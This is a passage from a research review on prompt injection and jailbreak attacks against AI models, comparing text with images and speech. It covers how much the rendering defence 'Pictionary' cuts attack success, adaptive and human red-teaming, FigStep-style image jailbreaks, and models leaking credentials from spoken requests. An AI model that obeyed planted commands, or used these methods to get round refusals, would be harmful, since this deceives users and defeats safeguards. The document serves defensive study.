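| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
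| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

No attack success rate rose when the text was delivered as an image, and most fell sharply. But the last four models still obeyed the planted command in about half or more of the DirectInject cases. Switching from text to image also changed how some models ranked. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2.6 is less safe than Grok 4.3 when the command arrives as text (50.8% against 32.3%) but safer when it arrives as an image (12.3% against 23.8%).

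Part of the DirectInject drop may occur because an image clearly separates the document from the user's request. In the text version, the document follows the request in the same message, so the model must work out where the request ends. Under OpenAI's rule, using an image also removes whatever authority the pasted text had. Neither explanation applies to AgentDojo, where the command is in a tool message in both versions and has no authority in either. The attack success rate still fell there for every model that the text attacks had broken at all, so the form of the content must matter in its own right.

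*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same drop. It tested six models, five of them not in the table above. Most kinds of command succeeded less often in page images than in text, although one kind held up well in one model. The models could often transcribe and identify the image commands they didn't carry out.

Misreading explains only a little of the drop. When Zhang and colleagues asked all ten models to copy out AgentDojo pages, each got at least 97.2% of the words right. A misread account number could still spoil an attack that the model was willing to carry out, because AgentDojo requires the exact goal. The researchers therefore recounted, treating attempts with wrong or missing details as successes. The image success rates rose by at most 6.2 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the text rate rose from 83.1% to 86.2% and the image rate from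 41.5% to 47.7%.

Very long tool results became hard to read when squeezed into one tall image, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's completion of the user's tasks fell from 83% to 20%. Splitting the same text over several pages brought completion back to 70%. If the attacks had been failing because the model could not read them, their success rate should have risen too, but it stayed at 1%, compared with 12% when the tool results were delivered as text.

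### Adapted attacks and human red teamers

Fixed templates test the defence only against an attacker who never adjusts. Zhang and colleagues added three methods that adapt. The first used reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that work, to find a short string of words to append to a template. In the second, an AI agent wrote whole templates, studied the target's replies and revised the templates. For the third, the researchers paid seven experienced red teamers, people who attack systems to test them, for 144 hours of work at a cost of about $20,000. The red teamers could see the target's answers and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model in one of the two forms.

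The researchers then pooled all the payloads the three methods had found and replayed them against six models, as text and as images, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A case counts as broken if any payload in the pool breaks it.

| Model | Text | Image | Cases broken, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% | 41 and 4 of 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% | 35 and 13 of 42 |
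| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% | 35 and 18 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 8 and 7 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 6 and 5 of 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% | 45 and 44 of 45 |

The case counts were calculated from the percentages. The paper gives 45 cases for every model, but the rates for four of the models are only possible with 42 cases, the number that the red teamers attempted.

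The same defence thus stops nearly all attacks on one model and almost none on another. For three of the six models, it reduced the number of successfully attacked cases by just one. Nearly all attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still worked, while few had worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 even without the defence. The fixed templates had never succeeded through an image against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in either benchmark, but the red teamers' image payloads succeeded in 17% and 12% of the banking cases, respectively.

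The most striking result, Claude Haiku 4.5's fall from 97.6% to 9.5%, depends on a system prompt in which the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under the default prompt, all the attacks they report had failed, often because the model put off a vaguely specified payment.

The pool also doesn't test every model equally hard. The automated searches never targeted GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and the red teamers never targeted Kimi-K2.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each of these models faced some attacks only as payloads developed against a different model.

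### How much of the drop is poor transfer

An attack may fail as an image because the model is less likely to follow instructions in images, or because the attacker tuned the wording for text input. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran their automated searches once against text input and once against image input. They also rendered the text-tuned attacks as images without changing the wording. Even in the attacks tuned for images, the attacker controls only the words, which the defender's software renders in a set typeface and layout.

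These are the results for the appended strings. The AgentDojo rows cover banking and workspace tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Text | Text attack drawn as an image | Attack tuned for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectInject, GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| DirectInject, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 14.3% | 56.1% |
| DirectInject, Kimi-K2.6 | 34.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| DirectInject, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
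| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.8% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 97.8% | 14.4% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, Kimi-K2.6 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

On DirectInject, drawing the text attack as an image cut its success against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 78.6 points, from 92.9% to 14.3%. Tuning the attack for images recovered 41.8 of those points, so a little over half of the apparent protection was only poor transfer. By the same calculation, poor transfer accounts for about 42% of GPT-5.4 mini's drop on AgentDojo and 53% of Kimi-K2.6's, but almost none of GPT-5.4 mini's drop on DirectInject, where tuning barely helped. In all eight rows, the best image attack succeeded less often than the text attack, so the models still obey injected instructions less often in images than in text after the attacker adapts.

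These shares are minimums, because a search can miss attacks that exist. On AgentDojo, the agent that wrote whole templates searched for image attacks against GPT-5.4 mini and reached a success rate of 4.0%, but templates it had written for text reached 21.3% when the researchers drew them as images. Whether a text attack also works as an image depends on the attack as well as the model. Against Kimi-K2.6 on DirectInject, the agent's text templates succeeded 85.7% of the time as text and 50.0% as images, while the appended strings succeeded only 3.1% of the time as images. A tester who had tried only the appended strings would have concluded that Kimi-K2.6 was nearly safe from image attacks.

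### Training as the source of the gap

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how companies train these models. A base model learns to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it on written requests paired with good answers. Images appear in training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about. A model trained this way would learn to follow typed commands but treat a command shown in an image as content to describe.

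Their first evidence is a comparison of four open models on DirectInject before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4% to 69.0% and of image attacks from 0.0% to 4.8%. For the smallest InternVL3.5 model, the success rate of text attacks rose from 14.3% to 90.5%, while the rate for image attacks stayed at zero.

The other two models offer much weaker support. The published rates all fit 42 cases, so tuning added seven successful attacks through text and five through images on Qwen3.5-0.8B, and three through text and one through images on InternVL3.5-38B. The untuned InternVL3.5-38B already followed injected instructions in 50.0% of cases when they came as text and 2.4% when they came as images, so its gap existed before instruction tuning. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that tuning seems to amplify the gap and may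 not be needed to create it.

The scoring may also make the explanation look stronger than it is. An attack counts only if the model produces a tool call that software can run, and a base model may follow a planted command without producing one. Two studies that used other measures found evidence against the explanation. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that instruction tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's obedience to injected text from 65% to 28%. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compared three pairs of base and tuned models on instructions planted in code comments, and in each pair the base model obeyed at least as often. Neither result concerns images, so neither challenges the gap itself, but both make it doubtful that obedience to typed commands generally begins with instruction tuning.

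The second experiment is stronger because the researchers changed the training themselves. They rendered 12,379 harmless instructions as images and trained three open models to answer them. The training data contained no attacks, and the researchers kept the parts of each model that process images fixed. After training, the success rate of image attacks on DirectInject rose by 13 to 19 percentage points across all three models.

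Teaching a model to take instructions from pictures makes it easier to attack through pictures. But a lack of such training may not be what produced the gap between channels, since extra practice at following any instructions might have had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a second copy of the model on the same instructions as text would distinguish the two explanations.

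If they are right, the protection may fade as models improve. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Text as Images*, treated weak obedience to printed instructions as a defect in open models and trained a model to fix it. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained models on user requests drawn as images, with a standing note to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. The training was meant to improve safety, and it made the models better at putting the developer's rules above the user's. But a habit of treating instructions in images as the user's would help an attacker who plants a command in an image. Agents that operate a computer from screenshots may pick up a similar habit.

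### The same commands as speech

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect is specific to images by converting the DirectInject documents to synthetic speech and giving two audio models the recordings without transcripts. Fixed attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded 27.3% of the time as text and 1.3% as speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. With the attacks present, GPT-Audio-Mini completed 91.3% of the users' tasks from speech, compared with 100% from text, so it had understood most of the speech.

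These rates match shares of the 392 individual attempts, not of the 56 cases, so they aren't comparable with the image results. The 50.5% text rate for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is also too low. The company's software rejected all 56 text attempts that used one of the templates before the model saw them, and the reported rate is only possible if those attempts count as failed attacks. Excluding them would raise it to about 59%.

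Text can also override speech when the two conflict on facts. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) played models a recording, showed them a transcript with one detail changed, and told them to answer from the recording. GPT-4o followed the false transcript in 23.2% of cases, but in only 0.9% when a correct transcript replaced the recording. The model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so a failure to process the audio can't account for this difference. In a further test on an open model, retraining the language model reduced its reliance on the transcript, while retraining only the layer that passes audio to the language model increased it. This is consistent with the preference for text arising in the language model rather than in the audio processing.

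A weaker response to spoken commands may partly reflect a weaker ability to follow spoken instructions. *Do What I Say* (2026) reports that, with no attacker involved, models do better with written instructions than with spoken ones on tasks whose answer is text. The test with single instructions ruled out a similar explanation for images but did not include speech.

An attacker who plants a false claim instead of a command may succeed as often with an image or speech as with text. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) gave models the same wrong answer to a question about a video as text in the prompt, as speech on the soundtrack or as writing on the screen. On one set of questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the wrong answer 53.8% of the time with text, 43.4% with speech and 56.7% with on-screen writing. For Gemini 3.1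 Flash-Lite, the rates were 36.6%, 48.3% and 49.8%, in the same order. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) found that misleading hints swayed models more when spoken than when written. The shopper's false refund claim contains no command, so delivering it as an image or as speech might not have stopped it from working.

### Costs, and content the defence does not cover

Models do worse on some tasks when they receive all their tool results as images. On customer-service tasks, three models' scores fell by between 0.9 and 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software and are scored using the project's own tests, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66% to 57%.

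Code is hard to edit from an image because an edit must quote the existing line exactly, so one misread character makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the software couldn't find the quoted line rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The final score fell much less because the agent can try again. Errors in long numbers are more worrying for the office assistant. On AgentDojo pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly but only 92.7% of those containing digits, @ signs or web addresses. It tended to miscount repeated digits, so an assistant that pays invoices from pictures could send a legitimate payment to the wrong account. The cost of running the models also rose by between 26% and 55%.

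Models may also reason less well about text they receive as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models school mathematics problems as text and as pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6% on text to 30.7% on pictures, mainly because it stopped writing out its working. The loss was far smaller for some models, and on scientific papers most models did better with page images than with text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a loss on problems shown as images persists in newer and larger models. Sun and colleagues closed the gap by training models on the models' own text reasoning, paired with images. Developers have good reason to do the same, but nobody has tested whether this training would also make models more likely to follow injected commands shown as images.

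Pictionary cannot protect against injections in content that is already an image. The supplier's scanned invoice is already in the form Pictionary would convert it to, and the attacker also controls its typeface, layout and pixels, which the experiments did not allow. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) finds that plainly printed instructions are enough to distract models from a user's request to transcribe the page. Models are also often less likely to refuse harmful requests presented as images, so converting text to an image can help a jailbreak even though it hinders an injection.

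Like the defences that inspect only tool outputs, Pictionary trusts tool descriptions. It leaves them as text, so a hostile toolmaker could bypass the renderer by putting an injection in a description.

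## Which commands survive in page images, and what more attempts change

Most models obey planted commands less often when they read a document as an image instead of text, but the size of the drop depends on the kind of command. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds on 191 questions about English documents from LongBench, a collection of tests on long texts. Each document had a text version and a page-image version, both containing the same planted command. The user's question was always text, and the system prompt told the model to treat the document as untrusted.

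An append command requires the model to answer the question and then add a line containing a marker, a string that appears nowhere else in the material. A format command requires the marker and the answer on one line, in a set pattern. A replace command requires a fixed phrase instead of the answer. The marker is harmless, but a real attacker might use the extra line to put a false phone number under a correct answer.

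| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image | Replace, text | Replace, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 71.72% | 11.35% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0.00% | 72.12% | 0.00% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0.00% | 5.11% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 97.85% | 59.79% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
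| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 61.63% | 1.92% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 89.26% | 6.69% | 3.60% | 0.00% |

When commands were switched to images, the share of append commands that Qwen3-VL-8B followed fell from 73.78% to 5.01%, while the share of replace commands it followed fell only from 98.73% to 77.96%. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed about half of the append and format commands in images and almost none of the replace commands.

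In images, an attacker who wants to replace the answer succeeds 78% of the time against Qwen and almost never against Gemini. Averaged over the three commands, the success rates are 31.44% for Qwen and 35.77% for Gemini, which makes the two models look about equally safe. Both averages are less than half of what they were in text. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the models differ. The command alone can't be the reason, because Qwen is more vulnerable to some commands and Gemini to others.

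Poor comprehension of the pages doesn't explain why Qwen obeyed fewer append commands in images than in text. On the 46 documents where its answers were perfect in both forms without an attack, it obeyed 72.39% of the append commands in text and 3.37% in images.

The attacker's goal also affects success rates outside page images. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents for industry. Across 3,000 trials, attacks that falsified content succeeded in 74% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, and attacks that suppressed content succeeded in 27% to 78%. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that browse the web. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of cases when the goal was to change the agent's answer, and in 7.90% when the goal was to make the agent change something in an application. All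 three commands in the page-image study only change the answer, so their success rates are weak evidence about whether a scan could make the office assistant send money.

### One model under different test settings

Qwen's 5% on append commands also depends on the test setup. In a follow-up with 90 of the documents, Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page, before or after the document, and worded it to refer to the user's question. Qwen then exactly carried out append commands in 51.11% of image cases when the text to add was a natural phrase, and in 59.44% when it was a random string. For format and replace commands with natural phrases, the gap between text and images disappeared.

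This follow-up counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced the attacker's string exactly. With random strings, Qwen nearly always tried to carry out the format and replace commands in images but often miscopied the string, so this rule understates how often it followed them.

Liu and colleagues then varied the conditions separately, mostly with replace commands on Qwen. Changing either the letter size or the image resolution within the ranges they tested moved the success rate by more than 25 points. Of three wordings, one did as well as any in text but worst in images. Success also depended on the command's distance from the passage that answered the question. Repeating a format command raised its success in images by 24.44 points, but repeating an append command made little difference.

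The look of the page can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the words stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that drawing the text inside a mock page of search results lowered attack success by a further 6 to 8 points on three models. Sun and colleagues warn more generally that tests on artificially rendered text can fail to separate the effects of rendering from a model's real difficulty in seeing.

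Letter size does not have the same effect on every attack. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that harmful requests drawn as images succeeded more often as letter size increased, up to a height of about 10 to 12 pixels, where success levelled off. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) reports that lower resolution makes jailbreaks more successful, even while the model can still read the text. A developer who shrinks the type to weaken injections can't assume that this also weakens jailbreaks.

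### Eight attempts instead of one

Liu and colleagues measured how much more attempts help the attacker. They wrote 16 versions of each command and ranked them by their success on 30 documents, separately for each model and for text and images. They then tried the top eight, in that fixed order, on 60 other documents. With *k* attempts allowed, a document counted as broken if any of the first *k* versions worked.

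The table describes the gap, which is the amount by which attacks through images succeeded less often than attacks through text.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.37 points at one attempt, 3.33 at eight | Significant up to four attempts, none at eight (100% in both forms) | Not significant at any budget |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Largely closed by eight | Largely closed by eight | Persists |
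| GPT-5-nano | Significant at every budget | Significant at every budget | Significant at every budget |

After eight attempts, the gap left for Qwen on append commands is about two documents in 60. Images therefore protect Qwen against append commands when an attacker has one try, but give almost no protection when the attacker has eight. For GPT-5-nano, the protection lasted through the whole search.

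Part of the closing is arithmetic. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, p<sub>T</sub> in text and p<sub>I</sub> in images, the gap after *k* attempts would be

(1 − p<sub>I</sub>)<sup>k</sup> − (1 − p<sub>T</sub>)<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose a model obeys a command 90% of the time in text and 50% of the time in an image. The gap between the two channels is 40 points after one attempt and 0.4 after eight, because neither success rate can exceed 100%. The model is still less likely to obey any single command in an image, but an attacker with eight attempts almost always succeeds. If the chances are instead 10% and 2%, the gap grows from 8 points to 42. More attempts can therefore widen or narrow the gap, and a test at one number of attempts doesn't show which will happen.

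Real attempts aren't independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, notes that near-duplicates, independent variants and adapted attacks produce different curves of success against number of attempts. It recommends reporting success per attempt as well as the running total, how varied the attempts were, and what the testers did after an early success.

Liu and colleagues never revised a command after seeing it fail, but Chen and colleagues did. Their injections, mostly collected from real websites, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks when first tried against seven agents. When they made up to 64 attempts and revised the injections based on the agent's responses, the rates were between 30.66% and 95.41%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the revisions from the effect of trying more often.

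### Unread commands and ignored commands

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to read the commands in images or had read them and not obeyed. They gave each of three models three separate requests. The first asked the model to copy out the planted passage without acting on it. The second asked it to pick the operation the command called for from four options and give the exact string involved. The third was the user's original question, with the attack in place. The results below are for images, with the command inside the document.

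| Model and command | Copied out | Identified | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.86% | 6.67% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 71.97% | 24.44% | 2.22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 75.56% | 48.89% | 76.67% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.75% | 64.44% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.44% | 55.40% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 36.58% | 85.56% | 2.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.11% | 91.11% | 37.78% |
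| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.78% | 93.33% | 57.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 95.56% | 98.89% | 0.00% |

Gemini's results most clearly rule out illegible text as the reason the replace commands failed. The model identified 98.89% of them and obeyed none.

Low scores are harder to interpret. When asked to copy out a replace command from a text document, Qwen obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases, which counted as a failure to copy. Its 6.67% for identifying append commands may likewise reflect trouble with the four-option question or with reproducing the string. High scores are limited evidence too, because asking a model to copy a passage draws its attention to text it might overlook while answering the user's question.

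A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test.

Another test replaced Qwen's page images with transcripts made by optical character recognition (OCR), with the errors left in. Qwen obeyed the append and format commands in 41.80% of cases when given these transcripts, compared with 70.96% for the original text and 1.11% for the images. OCR therefore recovered enough of the wording from the pages for many commands to work as text. This doesn't prove that Qwen recovered the wording when answering from the images.

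The researchers came closer to proving that models can read commands in page images without obeying them. They kept the page the same and changed only whether the user permitted or prohibited the operation it requested, without saying what the operation was. With permission, Gemini carried out the append and format commands in 100% of cases in both text and images, although it had rarely obeyed them in images when the user prohibited it. It could only have learned what to do by reading the page. Permission also made Qwen much more likely to obey commands in images. In text, Qwen obeyed nearly every time, even when the user prohibited it.

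When it had permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly every command in text but was far less likely to obey commands in images. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore be a failure to read the command or carry it out, and that resistance could disappear in a later version.

### Where the command sits inside the model

Liu and colleagues also looked for the command inside Qwen, whose internal workings can be inspected. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a state, for every token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a standard way to find which states affect the output. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some states from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Zhang and Nanda found that the results can depend on how researchers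 construct the second input and measure the effect.

For the second input, Liu and colleagues rewrote each command as a neutral description. They took the difference between Qwen's internal states on the two inputs at the command's position and added it to the run that contained only the description. At two early layers, this made Qwen carry out each of the three operations, although the input contained no command. Adding a random change of the same size didn't, and neither did adding the same difference elsewhere in the document. The effect was weaker in images, where it was strongest for replace commands and weakest for append commands, which matches Qwen's behaviour.

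Removing the difference from a run with a real command stopped every attack. This is weaker evidence because random disturbances also stopped the append and format attacks in images, so almost any damage may make those two fail.

A further test blocked the rest of the model from drawing on the states at the command's position.

| What the researchers blocked | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image |
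|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.63% | 53.13% | 83.33% | 79.17% |
| The command's position | 0.00% | 46.88% | 0.00% | 76.04% |
| The whole page with the command | Not tested | 0.00% | Not tested | 0.00% |

A command in text acts only through its own position, but when a command is in an image, the part of the model that processes pictures spreads the command's content across the page before the language layers receive it. A defence that finds a planted line and cuts its position out of the computation might therefore work on text but fail on images. Blocking the whole page did little harm to Qwen's answers in this experiment, but only because the command had a page to itself. If the command were on the supplier's invoice, blocking the page would also remove the invoice.

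These results show where the command is, but not why Qwen obeys it less often in an image, and they come from a single model with eight billion parameters. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* studied text alone in five models. It found that changing the state at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, had little effect on obedience until late in the network, usually the final third. The two findings are compatible, because a command could be present at its own position in early layers and influence the end of the prompt only in later ones.

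### What the user loses

Liu and colleagues also scored the models' answers without an attack, based on how many words the answers shared with reference answers. On the original questions, the six models' scores from images were 93.31% to 101.61% of their scores from text.

They then wrote a new question for each document that required the model to combine two pieces of evidence. Qwen's score fell from 59.22 with text to 36.71 with images, keeping 61.99% of its text score. GPT-5-nano kept 89.35%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept 96.91%, and the other three lost nothing. *VTCBench* (2025) also found sharp drops for most vision-language models on questions that require connecting several facts in text shown as images. An office assistant built on Qwen might find a price in a scanned contract but fail to compare it with the price on the invoice.

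Part of Qwen's difficulty with page images arises after it has read the text. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) tested Qwen on passages drawn in letters 15 pixels high. Its transcripts contained the right answer for 84% of the questions. Of those questions, it answered 55.7% correctly from the image and 66.4% from its own transcript. Some failures to follow commands in images may have the same cause, but the 10.7-point gap is far too small to explain the drop in how often Qwen follows append commands.

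Shi found that larger letters reduced this loss to 3.8 points. In the injection tests, larger letters also made Qwen more likely to obey replace commands, so a setting that makes its answers more useful may also make it more vulnerable to injection.

Models that reason in writing before they answer lost little or nothing in Shi's tests, because they quoted the evidence in their notes. They could also copy a planted command into their notes as text, and Qwen obeyed append and format commands far more often when they were in text. Neither study tested whether models copy commands this way.

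## Harmful requests posed as images or speech

Models usually obey an attacker's planted commands more often in text than in images or speech. The opposite is often true when a user asks for content the model should refuse. A model that refuses a typed request may answer it when part of it comes as an image or a recording.

### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested an attack called *FigStep* on six open vision-language models, using 500 harmful questions. The attack puts the harmful part of a request in an image and adds a harmless typed message asking the model to elaborate on it. The researchers judged the answers by hand and allowed the attack five attempts per question. On average, the models gave forbidden answers to 44.8% of the questions when the questions were typed plainly and to 82.5% with FigStep.

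Part of that increase came from rewording the request. On a sample of 50 questions, Gong and colleagues compared several versions.

| Version of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's wording, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep's image without the typed message | 4% | 34% | 0% |
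| Full FigStep attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

For LLaVA, the new wording alone raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 60%, and moving the harmful part into an image raised it to 92%. Almost half of the total gain therefore came from the wording. Putting the plain question in an image made LLaVA and CogVLM less likely to answer it.

CogVLM also distorts the averages. It often misinterpreted typed questions and replied that the image contained no information, although there was no image. Its low attack success rate on text therefore reflects these errors more than refusals. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for text and 81.6% for FigStep.

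*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) paired harmful questions with related pictures, which made the model LLaVA-1.5 much more likely to answer them. When the picture was irrelevant, the model refused or gave a warning.

### Success rates in 2025

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple changes to images and sound could get newer models to answer harmful requests. Their set has 190 typed requests, 570 image versions and 1,140 recordings, covering general harm, the sexual exploitation of children, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. They tested four models on the images and three on the recordings, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers.

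Typed requests almost never succeeded against the four models in the image tests. The table gives some results for the CBRN requests, which succeeded most often when posed in other forms.

| Form of the request | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep image | Llama-4 models | 75% |
| More elaborate image attack | Llama-4 models | Up to 89% |
| Most successful image attack | GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o | 17% to 24% |
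| Plain synthetic speech | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 19% |
| Plain synthetic speech | GPT-4o-Audio | 25% |
| Altered speech | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% |
| Altered speech | GPT-4o-Audio | 74% |

Attacks succeeded much less often with general harmful requests. FigStep succeeded in 9.1% of these cases against the Llama-4 models and the more elaborate image attack in up to 40.8%, while most altered recordings succeeded in less than 10%.

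These rates probably overstate how well a typical image or audio attack works, because Kumar and colleagues left out kinds of sample that had worked poorly on the models they were testing. They also contrast GPT-4o's 0% on text with 74% on audio, but the text figure is for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the audio figure is for a separate audio model from October 2024. The published audio results include no text baseline, so readers can't tell from them how much of the 74% is due to the channel.

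### The same requests across channels in 2026

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to six models in every form each model accepts. Their software drew the words as an image or read them aloud. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | Not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | Not accepted |
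| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

Apart from GPT-4o on images, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. None of GPT-4o's valid responses to images fully complied, and its 71% refusal rate leaves out cases where it gave no usable response, so it didn't necessarily answer the other 29% of requests.

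Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, found that models refused far fewer harmful requests with images than as text alone. They used 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with a text version and a version that combines text with an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% of the harmful requests as text and 57.0% with images. Refusals fell from 69.0% to 46.9% for Gemini-3-Flash and by an average of 31.6 points for four open models.

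The two studies' results probably differ because the studies present the harmful request differently. In *MUSE* the image contains the whole request in words, so a model that can read the image receives the same sentence it would refuse in text. In *MMAligner* the harm may become clear only when the model combines the typed words with the picture.

A third experiment supports this explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten open models 472 harmful requests in several forms. On average, the models refused 92.6% of the typed requests. When the harmful request was in an image and the typed message was a neutral request for instructions, they refused 87.5% of requests written as text in the image and 65.3% of those shown as a picture. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of the typed requests, 61.7% of those written in an image and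 10.4% of those shown as a picture. Some of the pictures may be ambiguous, so answering them isn't always a failure.

For requests written out in an image, the gap in current models is therefore mostly small, though *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) found that presenting harmful requests as images raised attack success by an average of 7 points. The small gap is weak evidence of progress, because putting a plain question in an image already rarely helped attackers in 2023. The fall in FigStep's attack success rate on general harm, from 82.5% to 9.1%, is better evidence, although the two tests used different models, questions and judges.

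FigStep still works against some models. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a test of three open reasoning models on 100 FigStep requests, with typed safety guidance added. The attacks succeeded 0.0%, 25.3% and 2.0% of the time when the harmful part was text, and 51.5%, 39.2% and 21.0% of the time when it was in an image. The gap between text and image has narrowed for plain requests and for some models, but it remains wide for requests that split the harmful content between the two.

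### Speech

Results for speech are mixed. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models matched text and recordings and found that refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly carried over to speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

It protected credentials, such as account numbers and access keys, much less reliably in speech. When users asked it to repeat, format or save them, it leaked them in 23.9% of text cases and 77.7% of clean-speech cases. The open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text, where they leaked most of the secrets.

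*RedVox* (2026) tested five open models and found that harmful answers were generally more common when requests were spoken rather than typed. In some models, even adding silence or noise to a typed request made harmful answers more common, although the words were the same. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 gave more to text.

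### Misreadings, judges and weak text baselines

A model that misunderstands a request can look safe. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts whose danger is clear only from the text and picture together, and had people label ten models' answers. They call a harmless answer "safe by accident" when the model failed to recognise the danger, for example because it misread the picture. Such answers made up 28.5% of the open models' responses. The least safe model, xGen-MM, gave unsafe answers to 14.0% of the prompts and was safe by accident on another 54.0%. A more capable version might understand those prompts and answer them unsafely.

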